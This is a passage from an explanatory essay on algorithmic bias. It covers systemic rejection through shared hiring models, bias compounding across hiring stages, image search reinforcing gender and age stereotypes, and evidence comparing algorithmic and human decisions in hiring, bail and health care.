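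Decisions based on predictions can preserve an old bias. If a group did badly in the past because hospitals gave it worse care, an accurate model will predict bad outcomes for that group, and doctors who ration treatment by predicted outcome will deny it care again. Some real scores are also meant to guide treatment by predicted outcome. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with poor prospects from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

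The paper's simulations show that the problem can arise with treatments that work on average and have ordinary effects, but they don't show that any real model has harmed patients in this way. The researchers recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then comparing what happens to the two groups' patients.

### One model, many rejections

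A biased model can also do more harm when many employers use it. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. This can lead to systemic rejection, in which one person is turned down everywhere they apply.

Suppose someone applies for ten jobs and has a 50% chance of passing each employer's screening. If the employers decide independently, the chance of ten rejections is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If they all use one model with the same threshold, a single decision settles all ten applications, and the chance is 50%. Each employer passes half its applicants on average in both cases, so no employer would see a difference in its own selection rate.

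| Chance of passing one screening | Rejected everywhere, ten independent decisions | Rejected everywhere, one shared decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 60% |

The second row could describe a group that the model scores too low. Almost everyone in that group still passes somewhere when the decisions are independent, but most of them never pass when a single decision is used everywhere.

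The records of pymetrics, the vendor of game-based hiring tests, fall between these extremes. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, the models rejected about 10% for all four. Of the 522 who applied to ten, they rejected 4%, or about 21 people, for all ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had rejected that share independently, about 3% of the first group and 0.02% of the second would have been rejected for every position they applied to. These are rough estimates, because some positions were more selective than others. Bommasani and colleagues accounted for those differences and still found more systemic rejection than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications.

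One reason the models' ratings overlapped is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so different models rated the same play. Employers shared 42 of the models, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. Most of the overlap therefore came from separate models that rated the same play similarly.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They treated applications with the same name and personal traits as coming from one person. Of the "people" with ten applications, 3.2% heard back from no company, compared with the 6.4% expected if companies decided independently. Across all numbers of applications, the results were consistent with independent decisions. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive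 to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive to employers, so none had a weakness that would lead many employers to reject them. Real applicants differ in skill, and some would get repeated rejections even if every employer used its own method. The pymetrics researchers had no independent measure of skill, so they could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. A better comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use different vendors.

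The researchers also tested whether people could avoid systemic rejection by applying more widely. They had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them, though passing meant only that a recruiter might look at the application. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only for jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

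People who faced systemic rejection at pymetrics could usually escape it, but only after a longer search. Most people in the records never faced it, because 84% applied only once. Those who do face it may find it harder to recover with each month out of work, because long unemployment makes employers less likely to offer an interview, according to research cited by Bommasani and colleagues.

### Small gaps at every stage

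A person can also face several decisions when applying for one job. Suppose an employer uses a résumé screen, a test, a phone call, an interview and a final choice, and each stage passes 50% of men and 45% of women. The impact ratio is 0.9 at every stage, above the four-fifths threshold. But of 10,000 applicants of each sex, about 313 men and 185 women get an offer, so the overall ratio is 0.9^5, or 0.59.

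Promotions can compound a gap in the same way. *Male-Female Differences: A Computer Simulation* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996) simulated a company with eight levels that began with equal numbers of men and women. When a job became vacant, the company promoted the person with the highest performance score from the level below. When sex explained 1% of the variation in scores, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation in men's favour, women ended up with 35% of the jobs at the top level. They ended up with 29% when sex explained 5% of the variation.

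The effect is large partly because only the highest scorers get promoted, and a small gap in average scores has a larger effect on who is among the highest scorers. The simulation also applied the same bias at every level. A real company might have fairer managers at some levels, or promote people for reasons other than their scores.

Later stages can also undo an earlier bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same spread of ability, and a biased first stage requires a score of 60 from men and 70 from women. The second stage measures the same ability and requires 80 from everyone, so equal numbers of men and women pass it.

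| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the first stage | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Pass the second stage | 20 of 40 | 20 of 30 | 1.33 |
| Hired overall | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.00 |

The first stage fails the four-fifths rule, but no woman loses a job because of it, since the women it wrongly rejected would have failed the second stage anyway. This holds only if the later stage is stricter, fair and measures the same thing. If it tests an unrelated skill, the first stage will have removed some women who would have done well. If the interviewer can see the first score, she may repeat its bias, as reviewers often do. A later stage with the opposite bias can also close the gap, as when a chatbot that slightly favours women passes its shortlist to a manager who slightly favours men. An employer needs to measure bias at each stage and across the whole process,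 because it can't work out either figure from the other.

### How portrayals strengthen stereotypes

Some systems can harm a group without making a decision about any of its members. If a search for "engineer" returns mostly pictures of men, people who see the pictures may become more likely to think of engineering as a man's job.

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues compared Google's image results with US census figures for 685 occupations. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the average occupation scored 0.08 in the census and 0.15 in the images, or about 54% and 57.5% male. The images exaggerated a real difference, though by a small amount on average.

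To test whether such pictures affect beliefs, the researchers had 423 Americans search Google. Some looked up pictures of 22 occupations each, others looked up written descriptions of occupations in news articles, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women, on the same scale. The associations were 0.06 stronger among people who searched for pictures than in either of the other groups. Written descriptions had no detectable effect, perhaps because many did not mention anyone's sex.

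An average shift of 0.06 is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but ratings for some occupations shifted much more. People who read about models rated the job −0.32 on average, while those who looked at pictures rated it −0.62.

Participants also took an implicit association test, which measured how readily they linked men with science and women with the liberal arts. The group that searched for pictures showed a stronger link than the control group, and still did three days later. However, the difference between the picture and text groups was not statistically significant, and Guilbeault and colleagues call the results only suggestive. The evidence that the effect lasts is therefore weaker than the evidence that it occurs, and covers only three days.

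Pictures can also distort what people believe about age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) found that women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although there is no clear age difference between men and women in the US workforce. In an experiment, 459 participants searched for a picture of each occupation and then guessed the average age of the people who do it. Those who picked a picture of a woman guessed an age 5.5 years lower than those who picked a picture of a man for the same occupation.

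Only part of that gap comes from the pictures, because participants chose which picture to use and may have picked one that matched what they already believed. In the control group, which saw no pictures of occupations, people guessed 2.15 years younger for occupations they thought of as mostly female. After adjustment for the occupation and the participant, searching for pictures widened this gap by another 0.84 years, which is a better estimate of the pictures' effect. Participants guessed right after each search, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

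Language models can reproduce the same stereotype in text. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, a model behind ChatGPT in 2024, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. On average, it made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and gave them 0.9 fewer years of experience. The researchers then had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and each additional ten years of age raised men's scores by about 0.4 points more than women's. Among young applicants, however, it scored women higher than men.

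A woman who asks such a model to draft her résumé will presumably correct an invented age or job. She may be less likely to notice if it describes her real experience too modestly, but the study did not test this. Feedback could also occur here, although Guilbeault and colleagues did not measure it. If people publish the text and pictures that models produce, developers may train later models on them, and those models would learn the stereotype from more examples.

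## Whether wider use of AI makes the problem worse

Harm from biased predictions could also grow simply because more institutions use AI. The case for greater concern rests on four premises:

1. Institutions are using AI for more of the decisions that matter to people.
2. A model's biases are consistent, and many users share them.
3. Existing checks miss many of these biases.
4. Harm can build up before anyone corrects it.

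If all four are true, wider use of AI will cause more harm from unnoticed bias. But people won't necessarily be worse off overall, because a model may replace human decisions that were more biased. If a company's recruiters wrongly reject 50 capable women a year and its new model wrongly rejects 30, the model still harms women, but fewer than the recruiters did.

### How many institutions use AI

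Surveys of employers disagree widely about how many use AI in recruiting. SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, surveyed more than 1,900 HR professionals for its 2026 research and reports that 27% of organisations do (House, 2026, *The Real Impact of AI in HR*). Common uses include writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews, so some of these organisations may not use AI to judge applicants. Hale (2026), in *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment*, also reports that most firms had not adopted AI for recruitment by September.

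Yet in another survey, 73% of hiring managers said they use AI in hiring decisions (WICPA, *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds*, 2026). The survey's sponsor sells résumé tools and gains customers when applicants worry about AI (MyPerfectResume, *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*). The survey also asked individual managers, who may have counted their own use of a chatbot. SHRM's lower figure is probably a better guide to how many organisations have adopted AI for recruiting.

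But the share of employers that use AI can understate the share of applicants who encounter it. SHRM found that adoption was highest, at 60%, among organisations with at least 5,000 staff. Suppose 10 large employers get 900 applications each and 90 small ones get 100 each. If 6 of the large employers and 21 of the small ones use AI, then 27% of employers use it, but they receive 42% of applications.

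Adoption is easier to measure in health care. A government-funded survey found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023 (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). About nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict risks to inpatients' health. Billing use grew fastest, from 36% to 61% of hospitals with predictive AI. Hospitals are also adopting generative AI, which writes text such as draft notes. In 2024, 31.5% had it in their records systems and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review.

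Wider use of AI often changes less in lending. Lenders have used statistical scores for decades, so a new model may replace an older formula instead of a loan officer.

US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 in 2024, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69%, based on a higher total for 2024. Clearer reporting rules probably account for some of the growth. Only about half of the listed uses were in operation or being piloted, and the list doesn't include the number of people each one affects.

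### Advice that works like a decision

Only some of these systems make decisions. Under current federal rules, a use counts as "high-impact" if the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Agencies listed 445 such uses in 2025, compared with 351 in 2024, when a broader rule also covered systems that "significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their special status between the two years, including one that helps FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of these cases, agencies justified the change by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for the decision.

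Employers' accounts of whether AI or a person decides are even less consistent. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before a person sees them. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a survey by another résumé company, in which only 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. A further 19% said AI screens out some candidates using rules that people set. The results may differ partly because employers disagree about whether applying such a rule, for example rejecting anyone without a driving licence, counts as a decision by AI.

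A system that only advises can still settle the outcome. If a program ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50, the recruiter makes every formal decision, but nobody has considered the other 950. People also tend to follow the advice they read. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) draws on the experiment in which reviewers followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time, and argues that laws requiring a human in the loop don't solve this problem. The agencies' reason for downgrading a system is therefore weak unless they have measured how often staff disagree with its advice.

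### Shared biases, weak checks and slow correction

The evidence is mixed on whether different users of the same model get the same biases. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large experiment in which leading language models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. Other tests found that models favoured Black applicants, and that the gaps appeared or vanished when the prompt changed. Two employers who use the same chatbot with different prompts may therefore not get the same bias. The evidence of shared bias is stronger for specialised products such as the pymetrics games, where separate models often rejected the same people.

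Checks can miss bias. In experiments, both human reviewers and models' own explanations have missed biases that researchers knew were there, and real hiring records show that pooled audits can miss bias too. Often, nobody has completed the checks. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact federal systems in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages their risks. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 57% told Chang and colleagues that they had tested all or most of their models for bias, up from 44% a year earlier, and 21% did not know whether they had tested any. Even a hospital that tests every model can miss a bias if it compares the predictions with a skewed outcome such as cost.

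The Dutch benefits scandal and Rotterdam's welfare model show that harm can continue for years, but Amsterdam found bias in its model during a pilot and abandoned the model. We can't infer from these cases how often institutions catch bias early, because any list of known cases leaves out the biases nobody has caught.

### The comparison with human decisions

Critics of this argument point out that without AI, people would make these decisions, often badly. The economist Mullainathan describes how US judges differ widely in how they treat similar defendants, and how the same judge varies from day to day. Judges also release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. In hiring, Kline and colleagues found racial discrimination by large employers, without any sign that screening algorithms caused it.

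The best-known comparison concerns bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released, which the study counts as a form of crime. They then simulated letting the model choose whom to jail. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The researchers found that either policy could also reduce racial disparities in jailing if they limited how many people from each group the model could jail, and that these limits reduced the gains only slightly.

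These results come from a simulation in which the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and assumed that courts would follow the model. Narayanan reports that when Kentucky judges received risk scores but kept their discretion, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This was mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities.

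Suppose judges everywhere release 50% of defendants. After they get the scores, rural judges release 70% and city judges 55%, whatever the defendant's race. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants are in rural counties, the release rate rises to 67% for white defendants but only 58% for Black defendants. Testing the scores alone would not reveal this gap, because it comes from how the judges used them.

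### Experiments in hiring

Field experiments give more direct evidence about hiring. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large company that trained a model to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. For some randomly chosen applicants, the company used the model's decisions about whom to interview instead of its recruiters'. Applicants whom only the model would have picked were 14% more likely to pass and get an offer than those whom both would have picked. The interviewers did not know whether the model or a recruiter had chosen an applicant. With the model, the company also hired more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less famous colleges and people without a referral.

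Cowgill argues that the model could learn from the recruiters' past decisions without copying their bias because the recruiters were inconsistent. Suppose they interview half of the applicants from famous colleges and only 5% of equally able applicants from elsewhere, more or less on a whim. The interviewed applicants from both groups will pass equally often, and a model trained on the results can learn that the college doesn't matter. If the recruiters had never interviewed anyone from elsewhere, the model would have no such evidence to learn from. Cowgill's theory predicts that models will reduce bias where human decisions were biased but inconsistent, and preserve or worsen it where they were biased and consistent.

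*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared a widely used commercial tool with professional recruiters. More than 3,000 people applied for real technology jobs, and both the tool and the recruiters scored 1,019 recorded interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the tool's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of applicants from under-represented racial minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic, was over 7 points higher. The tool's scores also predicted applicants' success in the job market a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. But the job market may itself be biased, and the study did not measure how well people did the advertised jobs.

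In the same experiment, requiring applicants to record answers without an interviewer present cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points for a live online interview. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recordings. An employer could therefore choose a tool that scores women higher but lose many of them before scoring begins, a loss that the scores alone would not show.

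How a model is designed can matter more than whether a model or a person makes the decision. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2025), Li, Raymond and Bergman simulated two models on applications to one large American company for jobs such as consulting and data science. According to MIT Sloan, there were nearly 90,000 applications, and the company rejected about 95% of them at the first stage.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees eventually hired |
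|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| A model that picks the highest predicted chance of being hired | 4.2% | 32% |
| A model that also favours uncertain cases | 24.3% | 27% |

The second model is designed to select applicants from backgrounds it has little data on. Suppose the company has interviewed 1,000 people with one kind of background and hired 30% of them, so the true rate is probably between 27% and 33%. It has interviewed only 20 people with another background and hired 25%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. An ordinary model would select someone from the first group for an interview because 30% is higher than 25%. The second model compares the top of each range, 33% and 44%, and selects someone from the second group. The result of that interview then improves its later estimates.

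Both models did better than the recruiters on the company's own measure of success, the hiring rate, although the rates are estimates because most of the applicants were never interviewed. A company that looked only at those rates would choose the first model, which would appear three times as good as its recruiters, and would more than halve the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants.

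### Whether algorithms are easier to check

Even where a model is as biased as the people it replaces, its bias may be easier to find, as Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A recruiter accused of discrimination can give an innocent reason and may believe it, and nobody can rerun her decision with a different name on the résumé. An investigator can rerun a model that way thousands of times, and can also examine the choices people made when they built it, such as which outcome to predict and which records to use.

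Bias can be easier to measure in a model than in people. Kline and colleagues had to send more than 83,000 fictitious applications to real employers to measure human bias. With access to a model, researchers could run as many paired tests quickly and without taking up recruiters' time. Bias can also be easier to correct in a model, which can be changed faster than the habits of thousands of doctors. When the maker of the cost-predicting health model tried having it predict a different outcome, the excess of illness among Black patients fell by 84%.

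Kleinberg and colleagues also say that these benefits depend on suitable rules. An investigator needs access to the model and to data on people's groups and outcomes, and someone must have a duty to look and a reason to act on the result. Often at least one of these is missing. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the health model's bias because a hospital gave them patients' scores, diagnoses and race together. Barcelona's employment agency had none of the vendor's information about how the platform ranked people, so in practice it could question its own analysts more easily than it could examine the software.

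Reading a model's weights can also mislead. Cowgill found that the hiring model's weights often pointed in the opposite direction from its effect on applicants. For example, a model may subtract points for inexperience and still help inexperienced people if the recruiters it replaces penalised them more. To learn whether a model helps a group, we have to compare its decisions with the ones people would otherwise have made.

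Human decisions can also be measured for bias. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a test for whether decisions made by a person or a program favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another. The test needs good records of qualifications and decisions. Algorithms have an advantage partly because they leave such records, but an employer could also keep better records of its recruiters' decisions.

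### Narayanan's criticism of fairness statistics

These comparisons all measure decisions and error rates. Narayanan argues that such statistics are only loosely related to what happens to people, and calls it a category error to ask whether an algorithm by itself is fair. Fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including its goals, its staff and its appeals process. Even if COMPAS had made errors equally often for Black and white defendants, we could still object to jailing people for crimes they might commit.

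A hiring program that chose applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 and would pass a bias audit, but it would be useless. Narayanan says that vendors of hiring tools advertise their bias audits but have never, to his knowledge, let outsiders test whether the tools predict performance. One video-interview program gave the same applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Employers use such tests mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres and seldom to hire the engineers who build them, a difference in treatment that no fairness measure for a single program would detect.

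Narayanan traces most of the remaining harm to broken institutions, a lack of explanations and appeals, and political disagreement about how far a company must make up for past injustice. When Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to qualify. Researchers can measure that gap, but Narayanan thinks the public, not scholars, should decide how large a gap is acceptable.

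He proposes that researchers study whole "algorithmic bureaucracies". For bail, they could ask how much harm jail does. In a study he cites, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing risk score can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, a court that made COMPAS's error rates equal would still jail people it should release. For welfare, researchers could ask whether an agency would help more people by spending its money on a better model or on more places.

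The Dutch scandal supports this criticism, since the rule that parents must repay everything did more damage than the model. The health model fits it less well, because a high score automatically made a patient a candidate for extra care, so bias in the scores also biased who was considered. Statistics are more informative when a score determines the outcome more directly. Narayanan accepts that they can be a warning sign, but not that meeting a statistical target makes a system fair.

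### Where the concern applies most and least

Wider use is more worrying in some settings than in others. The table compares five settings by how much harm a mistake does, whether someone can undo it, how many independent decision-makers a person can turn to, and how good the outcome data are.

| Use of AI | Cost of a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Independent decision-makers | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
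| Stopping benefits on suspicion of fraud | Loss of income | Slowly, and debts may remain | One agency | Poor, because they come from past investigations |
| Choosing patients for extra care | Worse health | Often not | Usually one hospital or insurer | Good for cost, poor for need |
| Deciding bail | Time in jail | No | One court | Only for people the court released |
| First screening of job applicants | One lost chance | Usually, by applying elsewhere | Many employers, but fewer vendors | None for rejected applicants |
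| Sending reminders about appointments | An unneeded or missing message | Yes | One clinic | Good, because the clinic knows who came |

The concern applies most strongly to fraud checks if the agency stops payments before it investigates. The claimant can't go to another agency, and the records used to test the model may contain the same bias as the model. The concern also applies strongly to choosing patients, because those a program overlooks may never find out.

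The stakes in bail decisions are equally high, but there is also strong evidence that judges predict poorly. A court that rejected a well-tested model because it was imperfect could leave more people in jail. Better questions are whether the court measures how its judges use the scores, and whether it should detain people based on predictions at all.

The harm from a biased job-screening model depends heavily on how many employers use it. When only one small company uses the model, a rejected applicant loses one chance among many, and the model may be fairer than the recruiter it replaced. But if a hundred companies use it, it could shut her out of most of the jobs she is qualified for.

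The argument is weakest for appointment reminders and similar office work, which includes some of the fastest-growing uses of AI in hospitals. Even these uses can do more harm if the institution acts on the prediction differently. A clinic that predicts a patient will miss her appointment could send her a text message, or it could book another patient into the same slot, leaving her to wait if she does arrive.
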